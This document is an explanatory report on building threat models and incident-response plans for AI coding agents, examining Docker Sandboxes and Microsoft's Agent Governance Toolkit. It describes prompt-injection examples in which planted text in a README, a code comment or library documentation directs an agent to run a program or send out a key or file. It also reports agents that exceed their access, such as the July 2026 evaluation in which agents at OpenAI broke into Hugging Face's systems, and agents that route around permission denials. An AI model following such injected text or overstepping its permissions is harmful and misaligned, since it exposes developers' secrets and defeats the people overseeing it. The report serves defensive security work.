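# Threat Models and Incident-Response Plans for AI Agent Tooling: How They Are Built and How They Fail

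## What a threat model and an incident-response plan contain

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it edit files, run commands and send requests to other computers. Teams that run agents have borrowed two documents from ordinary computer security. A threat model is a written analysis of what a system has to protect, what could go wrong and what would limit the damage. An incident-response plan sets out in advance who will notice a problem, who will decide what to do, who will stop the system, who will investigate, who will notify outsiders and who will restore service. Both documents need some adjustment for agents, because an agent can do harm with permissions that somebody gave it on purpose. It can also end up with access that nobody gave it, as happened in July 2026 when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company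 that hosts AI models and datasets.

### One request, from the user to a tool and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the date test is failing and fix it. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that passes it context, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. There the request crosses a trust boundary, a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. It matters who sent the request, because the developer has authority that a stranger lacks.

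The harness combines the request with its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool, and sends all of this (the context) to the model. The model often runs on another company's servers, in which case source code also crosses a boundary at the edge of the developer's machine.

An agent's model returns text that may propose an action, such as running the test suite, and much of the agent's security depends on the boundary between that proposal and its execution. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must validate before anything runs. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built on that separation. Its permission check uses the tool, its arguments, the state of the session and the policy in force to determine whether to allow the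 call, deny it or ask a person. The check applies flat prohibitions first, so that no later rule can override them, followed by the limits of read-only mode, the restrictions for the particular run, the host application's own rules and the defaults of the current mode. If no rule matches, the harness asks a person if the tool's own setting requires confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

The tests run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what code run by the agent can read, change or reach. The sandbox's wall and its network connection are both trust boundaries. The tests need the network because they depend on a library from a package registry, a server from which programmers download shared code. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. A list of permitted servers limits egress, but it does not determine the agent's indirect reach, which is what else the agent could get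 to through a service it is allowed to contact.

The harness then formats and redacts the test output and adds it to the context, and the model produces its next proposal. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds. The path that returns output to the model is also a trust boundary, because somebody else may have written the library's documentation or the comments in a source file, and the model receives their text in the same context as the developer's request. This boundary is easy to leave off a diagram because nothing seems to happen there.

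Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls a file, web page, email or tool output that the agent reads later. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of indirect injection, a user makes an ordinary request for a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The project's introductory file contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program, and an assistant whose commands nobody checks may do so.

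### The parts of a threat model

Adam Shostack, a security consultant, organises threat modelling around four questions, and most current practice follows him. The first is "What are we working on?" The team answers with a system diagram and a list of assets, which are anything whose loss, change or exposure would matter. For the developer's agent, the diagram would show the parts and crossings just described. Jin and colleagues list local files; credentials and other secrets; memory and session state; the outside services that tools can reach; the integrity of tool results; and the audit logs, which people tend to forget until they need them. UT Austin adds time and budget, which is sensible for software that can repeat a paid call indefinitely.

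"What can go wrong?" takes up most of the document. It begins with the actors, and for agents there are at least five worth separating:

- An outside attacker may write to the agent, plant text where it will read it, corrupt a component it depends on, or take over a service it trusts.
- An injected agent is a working agent that has begun to follow an attacker's text.
- A mistaken agent has no attacker behind it. It misreads the task and deletes the wrong directory.
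- An agent pursuing its task by unauthorised means is working towards the goal its user set, by a route its user did not permit.
- A careless operator leaves a password in the sandbox or switches off confirmation to save time.

Published threat models tend to describe human adversaries in more detail than the agent itself. All five of Dehghantanha and Homayoun's adversary classes are people or compromised services. Jin and colleagues go further and treat the language model as an unreliable component that can misunderstand policy or select an unsafe action, though not as a malicious party. This is reasonable for designing a permission check, since a good check gives the same result whatever the reason for the proposal. It is less useful for estimating how often the agent will propose actions that the check must block. In Agentao, a denial is added to the context as a message, which the model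 sees when it produces its next proposal. The message corrects a mistaken agent, but it may only lead an agent pursuing its task by unauthorised means to try another route. A threat model with one entry for "unreliable model" would not distinguish these cases.

The threat model next lists the boundaries and the assumptions made about each one. An assumption is something the threat model relies on but does not enforce. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system, file permissions and process isolation behave as documented. They do not assume that tool outputs or model-generated plans are trustworthy, or that instructions in ordinary language form a reliable security boundary. Their permission procedure also makes an assumption they do not list. It allows a known tool that no rule mentions and that does not require confirmation, so the outcome depends on whoever registered the tool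 having set the confirmation requirement correctly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun are more candid about their assumption that developers do not intentionally give an agent full control of production servers, adding "one hopes!"

Some assumptions concern the trusted computing base, the components whose failure would defeat the security of the whole system. Jin and colleagues include the host application and the enforcement mechanism, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the software that executes tools, the storage and issue of credentials, the index of private documents, and the model's weights and system prompt. Trusting the model seems to conflict with their view that operators must assume it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, since a system that depends on such a component for its security cannot be secure. Both positions can hold if the base includes the weights file,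 which nobody must be able to replace, but excludes the text the model generates. A team that lists "the model" in the base should specify whether it means the weights file or the generated text.

After listing its assumptions, a threat model states which asset would be harmed, and how badly, if each one were false. For disclosure of secrets, UT Austin uses a test from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent can leak private data through an injection only if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. The test does not cover other harms, such as an agent wiping a disk by mistake, which can happen without any of the three.

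Mitigations answer the question "What are we going to do about it?" They are measures that make a failure less likely or limit its damage. Which mitigations work depends on the failure. In an example from the same slides, a proposed code change contains a comment that directs the agent to send the developer's private key to an outside address. A saved checkpoint of the files doesn't help, because restoring the files can't undo the sending of the key. A permission prompt works if the developer reads it. A file-system sandbox keeps the key out of the agent's reach, and a network sandbox blocks the upload.

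The last part of a threat model is a list of exclusions. Jin and colleagues exclude a fully compromised host or operating-system account, attacks on the model's training, and misbehaviour by an outside service once the harness has authorised a request to it. Exclusions limit the threat model's scope and make clear what it leaves out, but the excluded events can still happen, so the incident-response plan has to cover them.

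Shostack (2024) words the remaining question as "Did we do a good job?" in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. A working group of fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, uses "a good enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* The second version suits agents better because a team can test many of its assumptions but never prove them. The group also warns against analysing threats without reaching practical solutions, which it calls admiring the problem.

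### STRIDE

The most common aid for finding what can go wrong is STRIDE, a list of six categories whose initials form the name. Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder devised it at Microsoft, according to Wikipedia's *STRIDE (security)*. In an internal memo, *The Threats To Our Products*, Microsoft's security task force recommended that every product team use it at the design stage. The middle column below follows the short definitions in Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the examples are for an agent like the developer's.

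| Category | Meaning | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A tool server registers under the name of a trusted one, and the harness sends it the developer's files. |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Somebody alters an entry in the agent's stored memory, and later runs rely on it. |
| Repudiation | Not claiming responsibility for an action | A file has vanished, and no record shows which tool call removed it or who approved the call. |
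| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | The agent copies a password from a settings file into a public comment. |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | The agent repeats a failing call all night and exhausts the month's budget. |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | An agent with read access to a code repository finds a deployment key there and publishes with it. |

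A team works through the diagram and considers each threat category at each element. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, teaching material drawn from Shostack's book on threat modelling, has a grid showing which categories apply to which elements. A running process is open to all six, and a data flow to three. *STRIDE* also treats repudiation as a question of what evidence the designers will have, whether or not anyone is lying, and this framing suits agents well.

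STRIDE fits agents imperfectly because its categories describe somebody doing what they have no permission to do, whereas an agent may do damage within its permissions. Jin and colleagues use eight threats of their own, and only repudiation appears under the same name in both lists. The others include the confused deputy, their term for a model that uses a legitimate capability for a purpose or a person that nobody intended, and the irreversible side effect, such as a command that deletes, sends or publishes. An analyst could force either of these into a STRIDE category, but would probably not think of it by starting from STRIDE.

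### A row for each assumption

A finished threat model can run to many pages, and its assumptions are the part readers are most likely to overlook. One remedy is to give each assumption its own table row with seven fields. The example row below, for the developer's agent, is laid out vertically with one field per line.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Sandbox to network |
| Assumption | Code in the sandbox can connect only to the package registry. |
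| How the team checks it | Before each run, a script inside the sandbox tries to reach a test server that is not on the permitted list. If the connection succeeds, the run does not start. |
| What breaks if it is false | Anything the agent can read may leave the machine, and nobody can call it back. |
| A mitigation that does not depend on it | The sandbox holds a copy of the code and no credentials or customer data. |
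| The signal that it has failed | A network log kept outside the sandbox shows a connection to any other address. |
| The first response | The on-call engineer stops the run, cuts the sandbox's network connection, preserves its disk and logs, and revokes any credential the run could have used. Nobody else needs to approve this. |

The fifth field is the hardest to fill in honestly. Suppose the team had written that the network proxy, the server through which all the traffic passes, also blocks known file-sharing sites. That would be a second rule inside the same component, so whatever defeats the proxy would probably defeat both. An empty sandbox, by contrast, limits the loss even when the proxy has failed completely. The signal needs to be similarly independent, because a log that the agent can edit, or that the failed component writes, is weak evidence that all is well.

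The script in this row shows only that one forbidden address was unreachable at one moment. It does not test the registry's own connections, so indirect access through the registry needs another row. That row should state the assumption that the registry cannot forward requests to other systems and give a different way to check it.

### The response lifecycle

The usual reference for an incident-response plan is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 2, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (August 2012), divides the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment stops an incident from spreading, which for an agent includes stopping runs and revoking credentials. Eradication removes the cause, and recovery restores service. The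 phases overlap in practice, since a team cleaning one machine often finds another that needs cleaning and returns to analysis.

In April 2025, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced this guide with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two, so a separate team could work through a cycle and review the incident at the end. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should often share lessons as soon as they learn them. Revision 3 therefore organizes the work by the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general catalogue of security outcomes. The functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The old phases map onto these functions as follows.

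| Phase in Revision 2 | Functions in Revision 3 | For the developer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | The team writes its assumption rows and settles who may stop a run. |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (improvement) | An alert reports an unexpected connection, and an engineer decides whether it counts as an incident. |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (improvement) | The engineer stops the run, the team finds the cause, and they rebuild the sandbox from a clean copy. |
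| Post-incident activity | Identify (improvement) | The team corrects the row and looks for others with the same fault. |

Improvement appears in three of the four lines because Revision 3 no longer confines it to the end. Revision 3 also gives fewer detailed instructions for responding to an incident, because Nelson and colleagues decided that these change too often for a static publication. Readers who need them must look elsewhere.

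An organisation's incident-response policy defines what counts as an incident and who holds which authority. The plan sets out a programme for carrying out the policy, and the procedures give the steps. Many organisations write their procedures as playbooks, which are prepared lists of steps for one type of incident. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes sample playbooks for AI systems. The plan also needs decision rights, a written statement of who may pause, isolate, notify or restore, and whose approval they don't need. Nelson and colleagues want the policy to specify which roles can disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that leadership may keep the decision for critical services. The older guide warns that organisations are often unwilling to let an outside contractor disconnect even a web server. If a contractor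 without that authority is on duty at night, a first response of "stop the run" is only a recommendation until an employee approves it.

The last two fields of the assumption row, the signal and the first response, link the threat model to the incident-response plan. The signal belongs to the Detect function, where staff declare an incident once events meet criteria the organisation has defined in advance. A team that has written down how each protection would visibly fail already has many of those criteria. Nelson and colleagues similarly note under Protect that staff who understand the protections in place are better able to detect their failure or bypass. The first response belongs to Respond, specifically to containment, where they observe that people choose actions more quickly when criteria and procedures already exist. After an incident, the team knows which assumption was false and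 whether the signal appeared, and it updates the threat model by rewriting the row.

Revision 3 could emphasise this link more. It labels its advice as recommendations, considerations or notes, and it lists threat modelling as a consideration, something an organisation might do to understand its attack surface. An organisation can therefore follow every recommendation without ever comparing its response plan with a threat model.

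### What differs when the system is an agent

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* traces older threat modelling to deterministic software, with known code paths and fairly stable ways of failing, and agents break many of those assumptions. Incident response has traditionally assumed an intruder. All seven examples of incidents that Nelson and colleagues give describe something an attacker does, but with an agent there may be no attacker. Their formal definition, which comes from a US statute, is wider and also covers violations of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. An agent that oversteps on its own can therefore cause an incident under that definition, provided that its action violates a written policy. If the only rule was an unspoken expectation, responders may spend the first hour arguing about whether an incident has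 occurred.

Containment also changes when there is no intruder. Responders sometimes let an attack continue to learn who is behind it, though Nelson and colleagues caution that the delay can be dangerous. Responders have much less to gain by waiting when the system at fault is the organisation's own agent and the harness has kept its records.

An agent can misuse a valid token that was issued to it. Security staff who watch only for failed log-ins and stolen passwords will miss this, because the agent logs in correctly every time. They also need to compare the agent's actions with its task and look for signs such as a new destination, an unusual volume, or a write by a run that only needed to read. Changing the user's password may not stop the agent if it holds a separate token, and other runs may hold the same token. The plan therefore needs an inventory, compiled before any incident, of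 which runs have which credentials.

Investigators also cannot count on reproducing an incident, because many systems choose the model's words partly at random, web pages change, and the provider may have updated the model since. Even if a second run from the same request goes well, that is poor evidence that a repair has worked. A team would do better to test the boundary directly, for instance by rerunning the connection check from the row above. Jin and colleagues include replay in their harness, but replaying recorded events does not establish what the agent would do next time.

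Investigators also need a record of what happened, and for agents much of it lies in prompts, context and tool calls. CoSAI therefore recommends that organisations extend their monitoring to prompt logs and tool traces. Jin and colleagues set a minimum record for every executed call: a permission decision, a start event, and a completion or failure event, in that order and each tied to a session, a turn and a time. An investigator can use this trace to tell whether a person approved the call or a rule allowed it. The trace may still not show why the model proposed the call, because the explanation may be a sentence in a web page that the harness shortened or redacted before logging it. Keeping the full text creates a security and privacy risk, since prompts and tool results can contain passwords and personal data. The threat model should therefore include the archive as an asset, stored where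 the agent cannot alter it and few people can read it.

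## Docker Sandboxes: a threat model drawn around a virtual machine

Docker, which popularized software containers, launched Docker Sandboxes in April 2026 so that developers could run coding agents on their own computers without exposing the whole machine. The threat model is spread over several pages of product documentation, which describe a boundary, the things that cross it and a number of cautions. Readers have to assemble the assumptions themselves. The most important assumption is that code cannot escape from the virtual machine, but Docker never labels it as an assumption.

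### The boundary and what crosses it

Each agent runs in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel, the core program of an operating system. The agent has full control inside the microVM, including sudo, the command that lets an ordinary user act as administrator. It can install packages, change system files and run containers on a private copy of Docker's engine. Docker's *Isolation layers* identifies the hypervisor, the software that separates a virtual machine from the host computer, as the control that matters, "not in-VM privilege separation". Although the agent is untrusted, it needs administrator rights for ordinary coding work. Restrictions inside the virtual machine would mostly protect things the developer can delete and rebuild.

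According to Docker, the agent can reach nothing on the host except what the user explicitly shares. The list of what crosses is longer than that suggests:

- The workspace is the directory the agent works on. The command `sbx run` shares the current directory by default, and the agent edits the developer's real files.
- Credentials stay on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's outgoing requests.
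- Network traffic also goes through the proxy, which lets connections out only to destinations that the policy allows.
- A store of skills, reusable instructions and scripts for agents, sits on the host, and several sandboxes can share it.
- A gateway on the host connects the agent to tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to agents.

A tool server that the developer runs locally has the host's permissions, because it runs outside the virtual machine. An agent isolated inside the virtual machine can therefore use a tool that operates outside it. Docker tells users to treat these local servers as trusted parts of the host.

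Docker describes two more crossings outside this list. Many developers run an SSH agent, a program that holds their private keys and signs with them, and Docker gives the sandbox access to it by default. Programs in the sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard. Docker advises checking the clipboard before pasting, which is sensible because a developer may paste straight into a command line.

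### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host. The host's kernel uses namespaces to restrict what they can see and control groups to limit the resources they can use. In its guidance on engine security, Docker tells reviewers to consider the kernel's support for namespaces and control groups, the Docker daemon (the background program that manages containers), and loopholes in the container's configuration. Docker also filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. According to Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?*, the default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls. The rest go to the same kernel that runs everything else on the computer, so the trusted computing base includes that whole kernel as well as the daemon and the configuration. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, describe code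 confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise."

gVisor places a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and handles the sandboxed code's system calls itself, without passing any of them through. When it needs something from the host, it makes its own calls from a restricted set, and a companion process called the Gofer manages access to files. To escape, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The host kernel stays in the trusted computing base, but the code in the sandbox can no longer send it requests directly. The Sentry and the Gofer are extra code to trust, and so is whatever starts the container, since a fault there could start it without gVisor at all.

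Code in a microVM runs on its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The trusted computing base consists instead of the hypervisor, the processor features it uses and the virtual machine monitor, the host program that supplies the virtual disk and network card. The best-known monitor is Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the research paper about it, puts its size at about 50,000 lines of code, with only a few virtual devices. The line count understates how much code a user has to trust, because Firecracker relies on Linux for scheduling, memory management and disk access. According to the project's own notes, Firecracker's security depends on a well-configured Linux host. AWS adds that Firecracker needs KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

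Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that the company wrote a new virtual machine monitor instead of using Firecracker, which has no native support for macOS or Windows. The new monitor runs on Apple's Hypervisor.framework, the Windows Hypervisor Platform or KVM. Docker promises the same isolation on all three, but each has a different hypervisor and host kernel. Trusting the hypervisor to maintain that isolation is therefore a separate assumption on each platform, and Firecracker's years of use in the cloud are no evidence about the security of Docker's newer monitor.

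gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation. But in gVisor's *Security Model* they warn against assuming that virtualization hardware by itself makes a system more secure. The outcome depends on how much host code the guest can reach, and they note that the supporting programs on the host often run without a sandbox of their own. They also leave hardware side channels, which leak data through shared parts of the processor, for the host to deal with. A virtual machine doesn't remove that problem either.

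### Four assumptions and what happens without them

At least four assumptions from Docker's text deserve their own row. The table includes only the three of a full row's seven fields that matter most here.

| Assumption | What breaks if it is false | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor holds. | Code from the sandbox runs on the host, where it may read the developer's files, tamper with the proxy and reach other sandboxes. | Little on that computer. The loss depends on what the developer kept elsewhere and how soon somebody revokes the credentials. |
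| The host proxy is sound. | The agent may reach forbidden addresses, including an internal company network, or the proxy may send a credential to the wrong server. | The virtual machine still protects the host's files. A firewall on another machine still filters traffic, and narrow credentials still permit little. |
| Allowed destinations are harmless. | Source code, or a password file in the workspace, can leave through a permitted site. | A workspace with no secrets or customer data has less to lose. |
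| Somebody reviews the agent's files before the host runs or trusts them. | The agent's code runs on the host with the developer's privileges, although the virtual machine has worked perfectly. | A private clone keeps unmerged changes off the host. Building on a separate machine without credentials limits what a bad file can reach. |

Docker lists five isolation layers: hypervisor, network, Docker Engine, workspace and credentials. They are not successive barriers, because the private engine is inside the virtual machine and the proxy is on the host. Code that escaped the hypervisor would already be outside the engine and on the same host as the proxy. *Isolation layers* does not mention any further confinement of the virtual machine monitor on the host, and gVisor's developers describe the lack of such confinement as a weakness.

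A user can check some of the sandbox's isolation. An article on DZone, a site for programmers, describes seven checks run in a live sandbox after an agent had finished a debugging task. The shared project was visible, but the developer's SSH keys and other repositories were not. Checks like these would catch a directory shared by mistake, but not an undiscovered bug in the hypervisor.

The proxy enforces the network policy and adds the credentials, so it has to process whatever an untrusted agent sends while having access to the developer's secrets. One serious fault could defeat both protections at once. A company can reduce its dependence on the proxy by forwarding its web traffic to a second proxy elsewhere. Docker's *Architecture* describes this option as experimental, and it covers only HTTP and HTTPS.

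Docker's `sbx policy check network` command reports whether the current policy would allow a given address. It can help find a badly written rule, but it doesn't show that the proxy enforces the rule. The connection check described earlier, run from inside the sandbox, tests both the rule and its enforcement.

Whether the allowed destinations are harmless depends heavily on the preset the user picks. Docker's *Local policy* lists three. Open allows everything. Locked Down blocks everything, including the model provider, so users must add exceptions to run a remote model. Balanced, which the menu highlights, denies by default but allows AI providers, package registries, code hosts and common cloud services. The University of Cambridge recommends it to its developers as a starting point, to widen for each project. That is practical, but Balanced already allows every address under Microsoft's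 Azure Blob Storage, where any customer can rent space, and Docker warns that a default such as `*.googleapis.com` covers many services besides AI.

The proxy filters by domain, so it may not distinguish between copying a public project from a code host and posting a private file there. Docker's *Network policies*, written for an earlier experimental version, said that the filter did not inspect content and that agents could use a broad domain such as github.com to carry data out. The warning in Docker's later *Policies* still tells users to allow only domains they trust with their data, but it no longer mentions agents sending data out. A domain filter also cannot control what an agent reaches indirectly, which was the weakness that mattered in OpenAI's evaluation sandbox in July 2026.

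### Files the host later runs or trusts

A developer runs an agent to get changed files back, but some files can cause code to run without anyone deliberately starting it. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code, can run scripts called hooks when a developer commits or pushes. An editor may start tasks when someone opens a project, a build file runs during a build, and another AI tool's settings may define start-up commands. An agent that shares the developer's working directory can change any of these. The change leaves the sandbox in an ordinary file and takes effect later, outside the sandbox.

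Docker advises treating these files like a contribution from an untrusted stranger and reviewing them before the host uses them. The usual review tool, `git diff`, doesn't show changes to the hooks, because they are stored in the `.git` directory. In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a developer describes using an agent to move a blog of 146 posts to new software. He checked that the site built, looked right and scored well, but he didn't audit every file and had never opened the hooks directory. He was running the agent directly on his laptop, but a sandbox with a shared directory would not have removed the risk from unreviewed hooks. This is one person's account, but it plausibly shows how review lapses when the results look good.

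Docker offers three ways to arrange the workspace, and they change how much depends on this review.

| Workspace | What the agent can read in the project on the host | What it can change there | How the work comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | Everything in the shared directory | Everything in it, immediately | It is already on the host |
| Private clone | Everything in the repository's directory | Nothing | The developer fetches the changes and decides whether to merge them |
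| No mount | Nothing | Nothing | By another route, such as a push to a code host |

With a direct mount, the agent can read and change a file outside the workspace if the workspace contains a hard link to it (a second name for the same file). Docker's file policies don't stop this because they check the path in the workspace. Symbolic links don't have this problem because the sandbox doesn't follow them out of the workspace.

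In clone mode, Docker mounts the repository read-only, and the agent edits a private copy inside the virtual machine. The agent can't plant a hook or alter a file on the host, but it can still read the repository, including a `.env` file that Git ignores, where developers often keep passwords. Docker says prominently that this mode protects the repository "from modification, **not from inspection**". The developer still needs to review the agent's changes, because once they are merged, a modified build file is on the host like any other. The clone gives the developer a list of tracked changes to look at and requires a decision before they are merged.

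Without a mount, the agent can neither read nor write the host's project. It then needs to get the code from somewhere else, and usually needs a way to send its work back, so the risk moves to the network rules and the credentials. Deleting the sandbox also deletes the files inside it. This is the safest arrangement for an unfamiliar agent working on public code. For daily work on a private repository, a clone in a directory without secrets is probably the better compromise.

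### A credential the agent can use but not read

Suppose the agent needs to open a pull request, a proposal to merge code, on GitHub. Inside the sandbox it has only a placeholder for the access token. It sends the request with the placeholder out of the virtual machine to the proxy. The proxy checks that the policy allows the destination, fetches the real token from the host, writes it into the request's header and forwards the request. The reply goes back to the agent, and the token stays on the host.

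According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy decides whether each request matches a declared service, which header to write and which value to insert. None of these decisions depends on whether the developer wanted the action. If a comment in a source file leads the agent to open a pull request with an attacker's code, the proxy adds the token as usual, and GitHub receives a valid request in the developer's name, even though the agent never saw the token.

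Keeping the token outside the sandbox is still much safer, because an agent without a copy can act only through the proxy and only while the sandbox runs, whereas a thief with a copy can use it from anywhere, long after the sandbox is gone. Token permissions can limit what the agent does while the sandbox runs, for instance by covering only one repository and not allowing merges. Docker's convenient option for GitHub instead reuses the token from the developer's own command-line tool, which may well allow everything that developer can do. Stored service secrets also apply to all sandboxes by default, although users can restrict a secret to one.

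The forwarded SSH agent works on the same principle. Programs in the sandbox can't copy the private key, but they can ask for signatures. Network policy still limits outgoing SSH connections, but it doesn't limit commit signing, which needs no connection. A team that treats a signature as proof that a person approved the code should therefore turn forwarding off or use a separate key for agents.

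Docker caches a service secret from an outside password manager for 55 minutes by default, and a change to a global secret doesn't reach a sandbox that is already running. A responder who only edits the stored secret may therefore leave the agent with working access. To contain an incident, it is safer to stop the sandbox and revoke the token with the service that issued it.

A real token does enter the virtual machine in a few configurations: when the user sets it there by hand, when an add-on turns off the masking, or when the user logs in from inside the sandbox with certain third-party agents. An inventory of credentials should mark these cases because the token can be stolen in them.

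### What Docker states and what Pangolin excludes

Pangolin Scale, a system for running autonomous agents in containers, documents its limits differently. Near the top, Quarry Systems' *Threat model* states that Pangolin does not defend against an escape through the kernel or the container runtime, the software that starts and runs containers. It describes Pangolin's use of containers as "not a hardened microVM sandbox". Its tables list a mitigation for every threat, followed by a column headed "Honest limit". It also states that Pangolin does not filter outgoing traffic.

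On these points Pangolin protects less than Docker Sandboxes. It also gives the agent the real values of the secrets the agent needs. It removes those values from its own logs only where they appear unchanged, and it can't remove them from what the agent sends over the network. But someone who reads the page knows to add a virtual machine around the container, a network filter and credentials that can do little harm.

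Docker is just as explicit about the workspace, broad domains, local tool servers and the readable files in clone mode. In each caution, it tells the user what can go wrong and usually what to do. But it describes the hypervisor as leaving "no path back to the host" and, in a comparison with containers, as providing "complete isolation". Docker's own list of shared resources contradicts both phrases if they are taken literally. Docker could easily add a statement like Pangolin's that a flaw in the hypervisor or the monitor would expose the host, and a security team would find it more useful.

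Docker is also vague about who the adversary is. The threat model for BoxLite, another microVM sandbox, assumes an attacker who controls all the code in the guest and knows how the isolation works. Docker gives the agent full control of the guest, which is nearly equivalent, but readers must infer that the agent may be hostile and skilled.

Some of the remaining gaps are inconsistencies. Docker's list of crossings describes the shared skills store as read-only by default, but the text of the diagram on the same page describes it as read-write. Other pages agree with the list, so the diagram is probably out of date. The difference matters because a sandbox with write access can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox later follows, which is why Docker places all the participating sandboxes inside one trust boundary. Docker's *Default security posture* says a new sandbox has no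 credentials unless the user provides some, yet SSH forwarding lets it use the user's keys by default. The description of clone mode says the settings in `.git/config` stay on the host, but also that every file under the repository's root is readable. That file can contain an access token, so a cautious reader should assume that the agent can read it.

Docker's security pages contain little about how to detect a failure. The command `sbx policy log` lists the destinations that the proxy allowed or blocked, which helps to spot unexpected connections. But the log depends on the proxy, which is the component a team would most want to check, and it would not show a changed Git hook. A team that adopts Docker Sandboxes has to add its own checks, such as logging traffic on a separate firewall and comparing the hooks directory before and after each run.

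## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: a threat model arranged by type of threat

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks each action an agent proposes against a written policy before the action runs, whereas Docker confines the agent in a virtual machine and places few restrictions on what it does there. Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit on 2 April as open-source software, in seven packages that teams can install separately. Developers add it to an agent framework, the library that supplies most of the harness.

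The threat model covers four components. Agent OS includes the policy engine, which allows or denies tool calls and can send them to a person for approval. AgentMesh checks the identities of agents that work together and gives each one a trust score. Agent Runtime sets privilege levels, which Microsoft calls execution rings, and includes the kill switch that ends a run. Agent SRE, short for site reliability engineering, monitors for failures and unusual behaviour and lets investigators replay what happened.

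### Boundaries, categories and packages

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes four trust boundaries: where people give the agent prompts, approvals and configuration; where agents pass work to other agents; where agents call tools; and where agents use the systems that build, publish and audit software. It then gives an example and a set of mitigations for each STRIDE category, which the table below restates in plainer words.

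| Category | Microsoft's example | Main mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A malicious agent impersonates a trusted one. | Signed identities, a challenge that each agent must answer, trust scores |
| Tampering | Somebody alters policies, audit logs or software packages. | Policy checks, signatures, logs whose entries are linked so that changes show |
| Repudiation | A user or agent denies having taken a high-risk action. | A permanent audit trail, replay, records of approvals |
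| Information disclosure | An agent leaks secrets through a tool or a message. | Limits on tools and data, filtering of prompts and content |
| Denial of service | An agent runs away, or one failure sets off others. | Automatic cut-outs, limits on rate and use, the kill switch |
| Elevation of privilege | An agent acts outside its intended scope. | Execution rings, allow and deny rules, approvals, trust scores that fall |

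Microsoft next lists the main threats and mitigations for each of the four components. It then uses a grid to match six threats, such as prompt injection and data exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), with controls from the components. After the grid, it lists nine residual risks and four configurations in which agents run without effective governance, and gives some operating advice.

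### One injected tool call

Suppose the developer's agent from the earlier example runs with the toolkit, under a policy that covers reading and editing project files and running tests. The library's documentation contains an instruction for AI systems to email a settings file to an outside address. The model follows it and proposes a call to an email tool.

In the STRIDE table, this counts as elevation of privilege because the agent is acting outside its scope, though an analyst could equally classify it as information disclosure. The table has no separate row for prompt injection, which is listed among the threats to Agent OS. The mitigations listed there include a policy check before each action, lists of permitted tools, approvals for sensitive actions, and filters on prompts and tool inputs.

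The policy engine evaluates the call before anything runs. In strict mode it denies any call that no rule allows, so the email call fails. In permissive mode it allows the call by default. A policy can also require a person's approval, though Microsoft lists unsafe approvals under time pressure as a residual risk. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the engine denies the call if it hits an error during evaluation. The audit trail records the attempt and the decision.

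Denying the call does not end the run, and an injected agent may propose another action. Ending the run requires the kill switch, which Microsoft lists under Agent Runtime and, in the grid, against "rogue behavior". The STRIDE table lists the switch only under denial of service, so a reader who started from elevation of privilege would find rules, rings and approvals but nothing that stops the agent. The threat model also doesn't specify what triggers the switch or who may use it, so a team has to decide both. It might decide, for instance, that one denied attempt to send a file outside ends the run and alerts the on-call engineer.

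The toolkit would probably allow the injected call if the policy were broader than the task. Suppose the same agent emails the team a summary every Friday, so its policy allows the email tool. If the injected call comes on Tuesday, while the agent is fixing the date test, the policy still allows it even though the task doesn't require it. In a similar example from Microsoft, an agent that may read a customer database and post to a chat service can publish the customer list, because the toolkit judges each action separately. Microsoft suggests limiting the tools available for each task, restricting where agents can send data and blocking arguments that look like personal information. It is also working on policies for whole sequences of actions.

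*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an interceptor that already does some of this. It keeps a history of the session and checks it for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it out. This would help with the Tuesday email only if the steps matched one of the seven.

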